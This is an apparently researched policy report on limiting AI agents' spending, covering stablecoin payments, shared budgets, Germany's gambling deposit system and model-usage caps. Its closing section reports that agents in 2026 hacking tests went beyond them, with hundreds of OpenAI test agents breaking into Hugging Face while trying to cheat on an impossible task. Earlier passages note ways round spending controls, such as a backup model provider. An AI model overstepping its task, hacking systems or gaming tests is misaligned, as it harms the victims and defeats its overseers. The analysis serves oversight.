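An operator can avoid card limits by creating a wallet, putting stablecoins in it and giving the agent the key. Visa, Mastercard and the card issuers then cannot decline the agent's payments, which do not go through them. They may see the purchase of the stablecoins if the operator used a card, but not how the agent spends them.

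A few companies, called facilitators, handle most x402 payments, and each could block many of them. Three facilitators process 71% of the traffic, according to Ling and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that 93% of about 53,600 sellers' servers used only one facilitator. If the three largest facilitators refused wallets linked to a faulty or malicious agent, the agent would lose access to many sellers at once.

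Facilitators are also well placed to notice a burst and could slow it for everyone. The busiest day that Wang and colleagues recorded had about 3.5 million x402 transactions. If 100,000 faulty agents each bought a file every second, they would make that many transactions in 35 seconds. If facilitators slowed the payments, they would also have to tell sellers to stop delivering, or they would repeat the problem at Thirdweb.

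A facilitator is easier to replace than the banks that served the spam trade, because an x402 seller mainly needs to switch its software to another facilitator or run its own. Ling and colleagues also note that the most common type of authorization lets anyone who holds it submit the transfer. The seller can therefore collect its money directly from the blockchain if it pays the fee. A facilitator's refusal will stop an agent only if the seller respects it.

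The stablecoin's issuer has more power. Harvey found that 98.6% of x402 payments used USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC, whichever wallet or facilitator is used. Harvey regards this dependence on one issuer as a weakness that the industry has hardly discussed. For anyone trying to restrain agents, Circle's ability to block addresses is also the closest x402 equivalent to a card network's power to decline payments.

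A freeze is more useful for holding stolen money that has stopped moving than for interrupting a burst of payments. Base adds a new block of transactions about every two seconds, so an agent can send its balance to a new address almost immediately. Before Circle can block an address, someone has to notice the problem, identify the right address and persuade Circle to act.

A faulty agent wouldn't try to evade a freeze, so it would be easier to freeze than a thief. But if 100,000 people ran copies of the same agent, Circle would have to block 100,000 addresses, most of them belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. It would also freeze money they might need for other purposes. A facilitator that temporarily limited the number of payments from each wallet would do less harm.

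The law supports freezes mainly as a response to crime and sanctions. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize tokens. Such an order takes time to obtain, and an agent that wastes its owner's money on forty-cent files probably gives no one grounds to seek one. Harvey notes that neither the GENIUS Act nor MiCA, the EU's main crypto-asset law, addresses payments between autonomous machines.

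Exchanges provide another point of control because they generally have to identify their customers. In the EU, when a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a self-held wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet. These checks can help investigators connect an agent's wallet to a person, but they don't limit what the wallet spends afterwards, and €1,000 would pay for tens of thousands of typical x402 purchases. Losing access to an exchange doesn't prevent direct payments between wallets either, as WikiLeaks found when Coinbase cut off its shop.

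The card companies now have some influence over x402. Forkast reports that every major card network has joined the effort to develop it as an open standard, and Visa says the Linux Foundation now oversees it through the x402 Foundation. The networks could press for the standard to include spending mandates or a way to identify agents. But x402 payments still don't go through the networks' systems, so the networks can't decline them.

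## Many cards, wallets and rails, and no common count

If an agent can pay both by card and through x402, its owner has to set a separate limit for each, and neither limit covers spending through the other method. Popular agents already have several ways to pay. Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, began with Stripe's Link wallet. PayPal and Shopify soon announced that it would also work with PayPal and Shop Pay, according to Asianet Newsable's *PayPal Joins Meta’s Muse Checkout Ecosystem*.

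### Five limits of $500

Suppose one person's agent can use a bank account, a stablecoin wallet and three cards from different issuers. The owner has capped each of the five at $500 a day, so the agent can spend $2,500 a day without breaking any limit.

If this agent gets stuck buying a $49 file every second, a single $500 budget stops it after ten purchases. With five separate budgets, the agent can move to the next payment instrument whenever one declines. Leaving aside the time lost to declined attempts, the loop runs like this:

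| Seconds | Instrument | Purchases | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | First card | 10 | $490 |
| 11–20 | Second card | 10 | $980 |
| 21–30 | Third card | 10 | $1,470 |
| 31–40 | Bank account | 10 | $1,960 |
| 41–50 | Stablecoin wallet | 10 | $2,450 |

The owner could bring the total down to $500 by capping each instrument at $100. But then the agent couldn't buy a $180 printer, even with the whole $500 unspent, unless the shop let it split the payment. Giving the agent only one card would solve the problem, but then it couldn't buy from shops that don't accept that card.

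Some banks reduce the number of instruments by refusing agents. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab don't let outside agents move customers' money. In the example, that would remove the bank account and leave $2,000. But Cross also reports that the payment processor FIS now recommends giving agents their own virtual cards with built-in limits. Each card would be easy to cap, yet an owner with three agents would have three more cards, each with its own total.

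Disposable card numbers make it harder for outsiders to add up the spending. When a shop doesn't accept Link, Stripe creates a card that works only for the approved purchase. A shop that receives ten such numbers can't tell from them whether it has one customer or ten. Stripe issued them all, so it can tell, but it doesn't see what the same person spends through PayPal.

Meta may be better placed to keep the total. Muse runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides, and a separate process called Sentinel must approve whatever the agent sends to the internet, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. Meta could in principle add up purchases there, whichever wallet paid for them. It would still miss purchases by the owner's other assistants, such as OpenAI's Dots. Meta also plans a version of Muse whose data only the user can decrypt, and any count for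 that version would have to run inside the user's virtual machine.

### One signal and 100,000 buyers

Even a perfect count of each owner's total spending wouldn't prevent a surge of orders across many owners. Suppose 100,000 people have told their agents to buy a games console if its price falls below $200. Each agent has a single $500 budget covering every card and wallet. A shop cuts the price to $199, and within seconds it receives 100,000 orders worth $19.9 million.

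Every agent has done what its owner wanted and has $301 left. If the shop has 5,000 consoles, it must turn away or refund 95,000 buyers. Their agents may then all try the next-cheapest shop, which sells out too. With a common count for each owner, these agents could have spent at most $50 million in a day instead of $250 million, but the count wouldn't have stopped any of these orders.

One popular agent could produce a surge of this size. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people had started using Muse within weeks and were spending an average of $200 per purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The 100,000 console buyers would be about 1% of those users.

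Stripe announced in late September that purchases by agents through Link had risen 38-fold in a month (Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês*, 2026). The surge was harmless, and users approve the amount of every purchase. Stripe didn't publish the number of purchases, and much of the growth probably came from the launch of Muse that month.

Requiring approval for each purchase spreads purchases out, because people look at their phones at different times. Some of the 100,000 console buyers would be asleep when the price fell. But according to Exame, the future features Stripe lists include budgets that would remove the need to approve each purchase. Once owners use these budgets, the orders can all go through at the same time.

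Damping this surge requires a count of the agents buying from the same seller or running the same software. The count doesn't need to identify their owners. A shop's payment provider could queue the orders and spread them over ten minutes, which would reduce the rate to about 167 a second. The provider would have to notice the surge quickly, and the shop would have to tell the agents to wait, or they might treat the delay as a failure and order again.

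### What a common count would need

The companies behind five payment instruments can't hold their owner to $500 in total unless they can tell that the same person owns all five. Three card issuers and a bank identify that person by different account numbers, and the maker of a stablecoin wallet may not know the person's name.

The Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, could link the cards of a firm's agents, but a household would need some other identifier. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that manages these codes, argues that agent payments need identity infrastructure because agents work across companies and borders. It says existing law can already assign responsibility, but proving who gave an agent its authority is harder in practice. Cross reports that Singapore's central bank will require banks to keep an inventory of their own payment agents. These separate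 inventories wouldn't link a customer's accounts at different banks.

The companies also need a running total to check before approving a payment. As with an AP2 budget, two payments that arrive together could both pass if the service only reported the total. The service therefore has to reserve the money for one issuer before answering the other, and release it if the payment fails. It has to do this in the second or two available for a card authorization.

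All the participants must count spending the same way. Some daily limits reset at midnight and others use rolling windows, so "a day" can mean different things on two cards. The companies would also have to agree on how to treat refunds and convert stablecoins into dollars.

Someone then has to decline the payment that would exceed the limit. An issuer can do this for a card and a bank can do it for a transfer, but for a stablecoin payment the wallet's software may be the only thing that can. If the wallet enforces only its own $500 cap and not the common total, the agent can spend $500 through the other four instruments and another $500 through the wallet. The companies also need a rule for when the counting service is down. If they fall back on their own limits, the agent can again spend $2,500, but if they decline everything, the outage blocks payments by all of the owner's agents.

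Competing companies would have to share payment data to keep a common count, and they have little reason to. An issuer earns money when a customer uses its card. If it refuses an otherwise valid payment because the customer has spent too much on a rival's card, it loses that income, while the customer gets most of the benefit. A law or a network rule would probably have to require participation.

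### What the card company can't see

Privacy rules can hide the information needed for a common count. AP2, for example, requires the agent to show each company only the conditions that company needs.

Suppose a mandate with a $1,000 budget lets an agent pay with either a card or a UPI account. When the agent uses the card, it shows the card's provider the card entry but leaves the UPI entry as a hash, which the provider can't read. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the software that obtains the owner's approval may also add decoy hashes, so the provider can't tell whether a hash hides a second account or nothing. The provider sees the $1,000 limit but may not know that there is other spending to ask about.

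These protections help the owner. A shop doesn't need a list of its customers' bank accounts, and one that knew how much an agent had left to spend could raise its prices to match. AP2 lets companies share mandates under separate agreements and leaves the details to them. Its documentation warns that a patchwork of private systems would prevent the industry from collecting common signals about fraud in agent payments. A shared format helps companies read one another's signals, but companies still have to send them to each other.

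A counting service could work with only a code for the owner and the amount and time of each payment, without the name of the shop or the goods. It could answer only yes or no when asked whether a payment fits the budget. A company could still find the limit by asking about different amounts, and ten questions are enough to work out what remains of a $1,000 budget to the nearest dollar. The service could reduce this risk by answering only genuine payment requests, but it would still hold a detailed record of when each person spent money and how much.

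### Germany's limit on gambling deposits

Germany already has a common count for online gambling deposits. Operators must ask people who register to set a monthly deposit limit that applies across all operators, or to keep the one they have already set. The limit can't normally exceed €1,000, under the interstate treaty published in Gesetze Bayern's *GlüStV 2021* (2021). Players can choose any amount from €1 up to that maximum, according to SBC News' *GGL answers consumer queries on cross-provider deposit limits* (2023).

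The German states' joint gambling authority, the GGL, monitors the limit through a central system called LUGAS. LUGAS has been active since 2023 and covers all online licences, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026). The treaty took effect in 2021, about two years before the common count began.

Suppose a player with the standard limit deposits €700 with one operator and then tries to deposit €400 with another. The second operator can enforce the limit if it checks LUGAS before accepting the money, because it will find that only €300 remains. If it reported the deposit only afterwards, the player would already have exceeded the limit.

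The operators receive the money, so they can count a player's deposits against one limit no matter how many cards or accounts the player uses. This avoids the main difficulty in the five-instrument example, where each issuer sees only its own card. The state can also make taking part a condition of an operator's licence, which gives the operator a strong reason to refuse a deposit it would otherwise accept.

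The €1,000 limit doesn't slow spending within the month, since a player could deposit it all in a minute. Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Drucksache 19/2593*, a state parliament paper on the treaty, describes other rules that do limit speed. Virtual slot machines have a maximum stake of €1 and games must last at least five seconds on average, so a player can stake at most about €720 an hour on them. The paper also describes a login check to stop people from gambling on two sites at once. A similar rule for agents would prevent simultaneous payments on different cards, though it would also slow agents with good reasons to make them.

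Some players can deposit more than €1,000. The treaty allows licences to set conditions under which an operator may give an individual player a different limit, which then applies across all operators. According to the state parliament paper, higher limits are for players who can afford them and aren't at risk of addiction. The GGL's *Häufig gestellte Fragen zu den Anforderungen bei der Festsetzung eines abweichenden Höchstbetrages* (2025) gives guidance on the requirements.

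An operator that raises the deposit limit must also limit losses. In the examples from GGL (2023), the loss limit is 20% of the deposit limit, but it need not be less than €1,000. For a deposit limit of *D* euros, the highest loss limit is therefore the larger of 0.2*D* and 1,000:

| Monthly deposit limit | 20% of that limit | Highest monthly loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €400 | €1,000 |
| €5,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
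| €8,000 | €1,600 | €1,600 |

GGL (2024) explains that the limits on deposits, stakes and losses are all monthly because they would otherwise miss their purpose. Exceptions to such limits can weaken any common count. If one company can raise a customer's limit everywhere, the limit is only as strict as the most generous company's decision, unless a regulator controls when companies may raise it.

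The limit doesn't bind unlicensed sites, and people disagree about how much gambling has moved to them. Germany legalised online gambling in 2021 partly to shrink the black market, according to a parliamentary question published by the Greens in the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament (Grüne Fraktion RLP, 2025). Critics argue that strict rules send players back to the black market. A consumer article in The Jerusalem Post claims that the rules are changing players' behaviour in ways legislators did not intend, but such claims need better evidence. Licensed operators would gain from looser limits, so they have an interest in high estimates of unlicensed play, while a low estimate would make the regulator look good.

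LUGAS data alone can't answer the question, because a player whose recorded deposits stop at €1,000 may have stopped gambling or may have continued on an unlicensed site. A better test would use bank records to see whether players who reach the limit then pay unlicensed sites more often than similar players who don't reach it. Stablecoin payments wouldn't appear in those records either.

The German system also has no limit on deposits by all players together. If a million people each deposited €1,000 on the same evening, the system would allow every one. Extending it to ordinary shopping would be difficult, since Stripe says Link alone works at more than a million businesses. A government could more easily apply it to a small group of licensed sellers. If the government licensed companies that rent out computing power, for example, they could apply one shared limit to each customer, however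 the customer's agents paid.

### Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect

In April 2026 Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a service that gives companies one connection to several agent payment systems. It lets agents pay with Visa cards and, where available, other networks' cards. Merchants can use it to accept payments under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared shopping procedure that works with AP2. At the time, Visa was testing the service with partners including Amazon Web Services and Highnote (Visa, 2026).

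S&P Global (2026) describes Connect as an orchestration layer, which coordinates payments across systems that remain separate. Connect would be a sensible place to keep a total for several cards. If all three cards in the earlier example went through it, Visa could apply one $500 limit to them. The bank account and the wallet would still be counted separately, so the agent's daily maximum would fall from $2,500 to $1,500.

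Visa lists "spend controls" among Connect's functions, but in its announcement it doesn't describe a total shared between networks or explain who would decline a payment on another network's card because the owner had already spent too much with Visa. Visa has announced a common connection, which companies could use without combining their totals.

### Walmart's agent profiles

Walmart announced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 and planned to introduce them in November. Customers can register each assistant under their Walmart account and either approve every purchase or set a spending limit. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

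As the seller, Walmart can count an agent's purchases whichever card pays for them, much as a German gambling operator can count deposits. But each assistant has its own profile, so three assistants with limits of $200 each can spend $600 together unless Walmart also limits the customer's whole account. A profile also doesn't cover what the assistants buy elsewhere. Amazon, which blocks outside agents, has no need to share a total with Walmart.

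Walmart also announced an Agent Gateway, through which assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse can search for products and buy them. Agents can't see customers' card details, and Walmart can block agents that break its rules, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. If a faulty assistant started placing thousands of orders, Walmart could block every copy of it at once, but only in its own shops. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools, as iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras* explains. The format helps an assistant and a shop exchange requests, but it doesn't add up the assistant's spending.

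Walmart's payments company, OnePay, has separately adopted AP2. It will supply payment details to agents and help set spending limits, merchant restrictions and rules for reusing a permission, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol*. Suppose a customer sets a $200 limit in a Walmart profile and another in a OnePay mandate. Unless the two companies combine their totals, the customer has authorised the agent to spend $400: $200 at Walmart with an ordinary card and $200 elsewhere through OnePay.

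### Overlapping protocols

An agent may use several protocols to make one purchase. One might help it find the goods, another might prove that the owner approved, and a third might move the money. Their limits cover different things:

| System | What it gives companies in common | Spending it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Commerce Connect | One connection to several networks and protocols | Possibly payments through Connect, but Visa has announced no shared total |
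| Walmart Agent Profiles | Nothing beyond Walmart | An assistant's purchases at Walmart |
| Walmart Agent Gateway | A message format | None announced |
| AP2 | A format for signed permissions | Payments under one mandate, if the providers share their totals |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A format for requesting payment tokens | One checkout |
| EMVCo's proposed Intent Services | A record of the customer's permission | Card payments under that permission |

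EMVCo's draft comes closest to a common count, though only for cards. A protocol's count can also omit purchases. If a shop doesn't support AP2 mandates, it can return an error, and the agent's software may then switch to an ordinary checkout, where spending doesn't count toward the AP2 budget.

The FIDO Alliance's working groups could bring some of these systems together. The alliance wants companies to be able to verify who authorised an agent and "with what limits". An issuer could then confirm that an owner set a $500 budget, but to enforce it, the issuer would also need to know how much of the $500 was left.

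Better standards may also make it easier for agents to switch between payment instruments. Kaushik lists choosing the best payment rail as something agents can do for their owners. An agent that does this well will try the bank account when a card is declined.

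## The model-usage bill as a brake, and falling prices

An agent with no card or wallet can still download files and send e-mails, but someone usually pays each time it calls its language model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers charge by the model token, a short piece of text, often only part of a word. These tokens are unrelated to the ones that stand in for card numbers. The bill grows with the agent's activity even when it buys nothing, so a limit on the bill could stop a loop that no card issuer would see.

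### What happens at the limit

OpenAI's guide *Spend limits* describes two controls for business customers. An alert sends a notification when the month's spending reaches a chosen amount, but the agent keeps running. A hard limit makes OpenAI refuse further requests until the next month or until someone raises the limit. To set a hard limit, the customer must both enter a monthly amount and switch on enforcement. OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous" and that spending can slightly exceed the limit, but it doesn't say how long the delay is.

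In May 2024 OpenAI introduced hard monthly caps that rejected requests once a customer reached them. The programmer Simon Willison, who had wanted the feature "for ages", was pleased that he could publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it went viral (Willison, 2024). Customers later found that the budgets had become soft thresholds, as a contributor to OpenAI's forum explained in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. Another thread, *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, includes a warning from the user ea016 that a customer whose access key leaked could then face a bill of up to $200,000 a month. OpenAI has since restored the hard limits.

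Anthropic caps most customers whether they ask for it or not. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can set a lower limit themselves. Larger customers with their own arrangements have no cap. The agent's software gets a different reply in each case:

| Control | Reply to the agent's software | When access returns |
|---|---|---|
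| OpenAI alert | The normal answer | Access never stops |
| OpenAI hard limit | Error 429, with a code naming the limit | Next month, or when someone raises the limit |
| Anthropic, customer's own limit | Error 400, with a message saying when access resumes | At the stated time, or when someone raises the limit |
| Anthropic, tier cap | Error 429, with no waiting time | First of the next month, or on a higher tier |

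Software often responds to error 429, the web's standard code for "too many requests", by waiting briefly and trying again. Once an account reaches Anthropic's tier cap, those retries keep failing, which is harmless. An agent can respond to a declined card by working out another way to pay, but it can't plan anything without access to its model. Programs it has already started will keep running, though, and if the developer has set up a second provider as a backup, the agent may be able to get around the limit.

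### Limits on speed

How quickly a monthly cap stops an agent depends on how fast the agent is allowed to run. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic lets a customer send the Claude Opus 5.5 model 2 million input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (the default rates in Anthropic's cost-tracking software for unrecognised models), using the full allowance costs $20 a minute, so a $500 cap lasts 25 minutes. On the top standard tier, the same model can cost $100 a minute, and the $200,000 cap lasts 33 hours.

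Anthropic also sets a "ramp limit" on how quickly usage can grow, which slows bursts without restricting steady use. Each minute, a customer's usage of a given model can exceed its recent one-minute peak by only a fixed amount, which varies by model. If the recent peak were 100,000 tokens a minute and the allowed increase were 50,000, a runaway agent would need 38 minutes to reach 2 million tokens a minute.

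The model-usage bill also counts many people's agents together. If the 100,000 faulty shopping agents all came from one company, that company would probably pay for their model calls through one account. Card issuers would see 100,000 customers making small purchases, but Anthropic would see a sharp rise in one customer's usage. The ramp limit would then slow every copy at once, including any that still worked properly. This works only if the fault makes the agents use the model more. A bug in ordinary code that repeated a purchase without consulting the model might not raise usage at all. Ramp limits also don't apply to work that customers submit in batches.

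Many employees of a company may share one account. Anthropic sells businesses a gateway, a server that passes employees' requests to the model and can cap each person's spending by the day, week or month. Anthropic warns in *Claude apps gateway spend limits* that without caps, "one runaway agent fleet can spend the organization's entire commitment."

The gateway has the same weakness as a card budget with a lagging total. It adds up the cost after each response and refuses new requests once the employee is over the cap, so requests already under way go through. An employee with $1 left whose 200 agents each send a $2 request at once will end up $399 over. If the database that holds the totals fails, the gateway lets requests through by default, although a company can choose to block them. A cap on a group applies to each member separately, so a cap of $500 a month on a group of 1,000 employees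 permits $500,000 a month in total.

### A $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, relay the story of an engineering team that set four research agents to work in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. The team had set no budget or stopping condition, and nobody was watching the costs. Ye and Tan take the story from another source and don't name the team or its provider, so the details are hard to check.

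The bill averaged about $4,270 a day, or $3 a minute. If the agents spent at a steady rate, a $100 daily budget would have stopped them in 34 minutes and Anthropic's $500 tier cap in less than three hours. They would never have reached the $200,000 cap, and an alert would have helped only if someone had read it.

### Testing enforced budgets

Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a "contract" that sets limits on such things as model tokens, tool calls and time, along with conditions for success. The agent sees how much of its budget remains. Separate software counts what it uses after each action and halts it when it goes over, whether or not it cooperates. They ran four experiments, using two of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

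| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 coding problems | 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, or no token limit and six rounds | 3,461 tokens per problem with a contract, 34,606 without; 52.9% solved with, 60.0% without |
| 50 research topics, three agents each | A 100,000-token budget divided among the agents, or no limits | The agents' allowances never added up to more than the total |
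| 50 logic puzzles | No extended reasoning and 30 seconds, a little and 60, or more and 90 | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, or no contract | 23% fewer tokens with a contract; one agent without a contract never finished |

In the coding experiment, contracts cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The lower variance matters because a few enormous runs can make up most of a bill. But the token budget itself can seldom have stopped a run, since the average run under contract used only 7% of its 50,000 tokens. The agents under contract were also allowed half as many rounds and were reminded how much they had left. They made half as many calls to the model as the agents without contracts and used about a fifth as many tokens per call, which suggests that the round limit and the reminders caused most of the reduction.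 Reminders are of little use if an agent doesn't act on them, and Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight budget stated in their instructions.

Agents under contract also solved five fewer of the 70 problems than agents without contracts, but the sample is too small to tell whether the contracts hurt performance or the difference was due to chance.

In one trial of the research experiment, the software halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens, 40% more than its 40,000-token allowance. Nobody knows how many tokens a call will use until it ends, so a budget enforced this way can only prevent the next call, not interrupt the current one. The rule that agents' allowances may not add up to more than the total could also fill the gap AP2 leaves when one agent shares its mandate with others.

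### What $100 buys a year later

If an owner gives an agent $100 a day for model use and each task costs $1, the agent can do 100 tasks a day. If the price per task falls fivefold in a year, the same budget pays for 500 tasks a day. If it falls tenfold, the budget pays for 1,000, and 10,000 after a second such year. To hold the agent to 100 tasks a day after the first year, the owner would have to cut the daily budget to $20 in the first case or $10 in the second. Nothing would prompt the owner to make that cut, since the bill never goes above $100 a day.

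Researchers dispute how fast prices are falling, partly because they hold different things constant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, it estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance, with whichever model and settings were cheapest, was falling 13-fold a year.

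In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated how the cost of running three sets of test questions, in science, mathematics and software engineering, changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. For a fixed score, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. The software estimate is the least certain because it uses only 19 models. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

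Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and best models on these tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Those models were larger and produced longer reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a slower decline. He compared the list prices of hundreds of models with their benchmark scores from January 2025 to July 2026. At constant quality, the price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), with all of the fall in 2025. His estimate differs from those of Epoch and Gundlach and colleagues partly because he includes models across the whole market, not just the cheapest at each level.

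Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the answer depends on the period:

| Period, ending July 2026 | Estimated yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Up 36% |
| From September 2025 | Up 120% |
| From March 2026 | Down 38% |

The three estimates also use different statistical windows, and all are compatible with no change. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. He has withdrawn a finding on task prices that appeared in the paper's first version, and he notes that his data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's figure.

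These rates have very different consequences for the $100 budget:

| Yearly change in price | Tasks after one year | Tasks after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 1,300 | 16,900 |
| Falls tenfold (Gundlach and colleagues, fixed score) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Falls fivefold (Gundlach and colleagues, fixed score) | 500 | 2,500 |
| Falls 40% (Zhu, if each task uses as many tokens as before) | 167 | 278 |
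| Rises threefold (Gundlach and colleagues, newest models) | 33 | 11 |
| Rises eighteenfold (Gundlach and colleagues, newest models) | 5 | None |

The rows for a fixed level of performance matter most for a brake on harmful activity, because an agent can now use a cheaper model for a task that needed last year's best one. The budget still restrains an agent that needs the newest model, but only until a cheaper model can do the same work.

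The timing also depends on the owner. Zhu finds that the list prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, so the quality-adjusted decline came from new models. If an agent stays on one model, its budget will usually buy only slightly more each year, then suddenly much more when the owner switches to a newer one. However, OpenAI has cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% since its launch, according to Fortune (2026), so a budget for that model now buys five times as much.

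Owners don't seem to be lowering their budgets as token prices fall. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

### Why tokens get cheaper and tasks may not

The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token, added up over the different kinds of token. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $2 but a task that took 100,000 tokens now takes 500,000, the task still costs $1.

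Models that reason before answering use more tokens, and agents use even more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares agents that write software with simpler coding tasks and attributes most of the agents' cost to input. An agent typically rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far before each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten steps, but about 5 million over 100 steps. According to Epoch AI, the harder tasks models can now do often need more steps.

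Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed and kept in a cache. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. At the lowest reasoning setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. An output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one, so two agents that use the same number of tokens could run up very different bills.

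A tight budget doesn't necessarily restrict AI agents to short tasks. In an analysis published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the length of tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about every three months, even with spending capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a person would cost. A cap set as a share of human wages would therefore have allowed steadily longer tasks.

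### Agents without a metered bill

Some agents don't run up a bill, or someone else pays it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that as of November 2025, open models offered much of the best value at low and medium cost, though closed models still got the highest scores.

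An agent on its owner's computer still uses electricity. A machine that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $2.40 at 20 cents each. That cost is the same whether the agent is doing useful work or stuck in a loop, and no provider can refuse its next request. But the hardware limits its speed. At 50 output tokens a second, it could produce about 4.3 million tokens a day. An owner who wanted more would have to buy another machine or rent one from a company that would bill for it and could refuse service.

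Flat subscriptions and free accounts don't charge by usage, so the bill won't alert the owner to heavy use. A person who pays $20 a month sees the same bill whether an agent has sent ten requests or ten thousand. The provider bears the extra cost, so it has a reason to limit usage, and its limits are then the only brake. These limits apply to each account separately, so an operator who can open more accounts gets more usage. Anthropic slows this by giving new organisations lower limits at first, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

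AI companies could also stop charging ordinary business customers by usage. Fortune reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like large customers to pay only for completed work. An agent caught in a loop completes nothing, so it might cost its owner nothing under such a contract. OpenAI would be paying for the computing and would have good reason to stop the loop, but the owner's budget would no longer limit it.

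Someone who runs an agent on stolen credentials doesn't pay for its usage. A hard limit protects the victim and cuts the thief off, but only from that account. A thief with 20 stolen keys, each with a $500 monthly limit, can still use $10,000 worth of computing a month. As prices fall, the same limits allow more usage, for thieves as well as honest customers.

### Counting tokens or actions

Price cuts would not loosen a cap on model tokens, but efficiency gains would. In Ye and Tan's coding experiment, a million tokens would have covered about 29 problems without contracts and 289 with them. Whoever sets the cap must also decide which tokens to count. Anthropic's standard input limits ignore cached tokens, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. Counting cached tokens would limit an agent that keeps rereading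 the same material, but it would also penalise long tasks that cost little to run.

A cap on actions, such as 100 e-mails or 20 purchases a day, does not loosen as models become cheaper or more efficient. It is also easier to enforce exactly. Ye and Tan note that software can count steps and calls to outside services and stop at the limit, but can enforce a limit on cost only approximately. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as one action. An agent that may run only ten commands a day could use one of them to start a program that sends 10,000 e-mails.

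It therefore matters where the count takes place:

| Daily cap | What can loosen it | Does it bind an agent on its owner's own hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of model use, enforced by the provider | Cheaper models | No |
| 1 million model tokens, enforced by the provider | Models that need fewer tokens | No |
| 100 e-mails, enforced by the agent's software | Programs that send many e-mails in one step | Only while the owner leaves it on |
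| 100 e-mails, enforced by the e-mail provider | Additional e-mail accounts | Yes, if it uses that provider |

An e-mail provider can limit the number of messages an account sends without knowing which model wrote them or who paid for it, much as India's NPCI can limit balance checks without identifying the software that sends them. An agent with a stolen key or its own graphics card would face the same limit as any other. The provider would still need to stop the agent from opening a second account, and every other service the agent uses would need its own limit.

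## Harmful agent activity that costs little or nothing

In 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests set by AI companies and a British government institute went beyond the tests and broke into the computers of several organisations. The main reports on these incidents don't describe an agent paying for anything, so a card budget or a signed mandate would have had no spending to limit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

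Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its machines, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had an impossible test task and were looking for ways to cheat.

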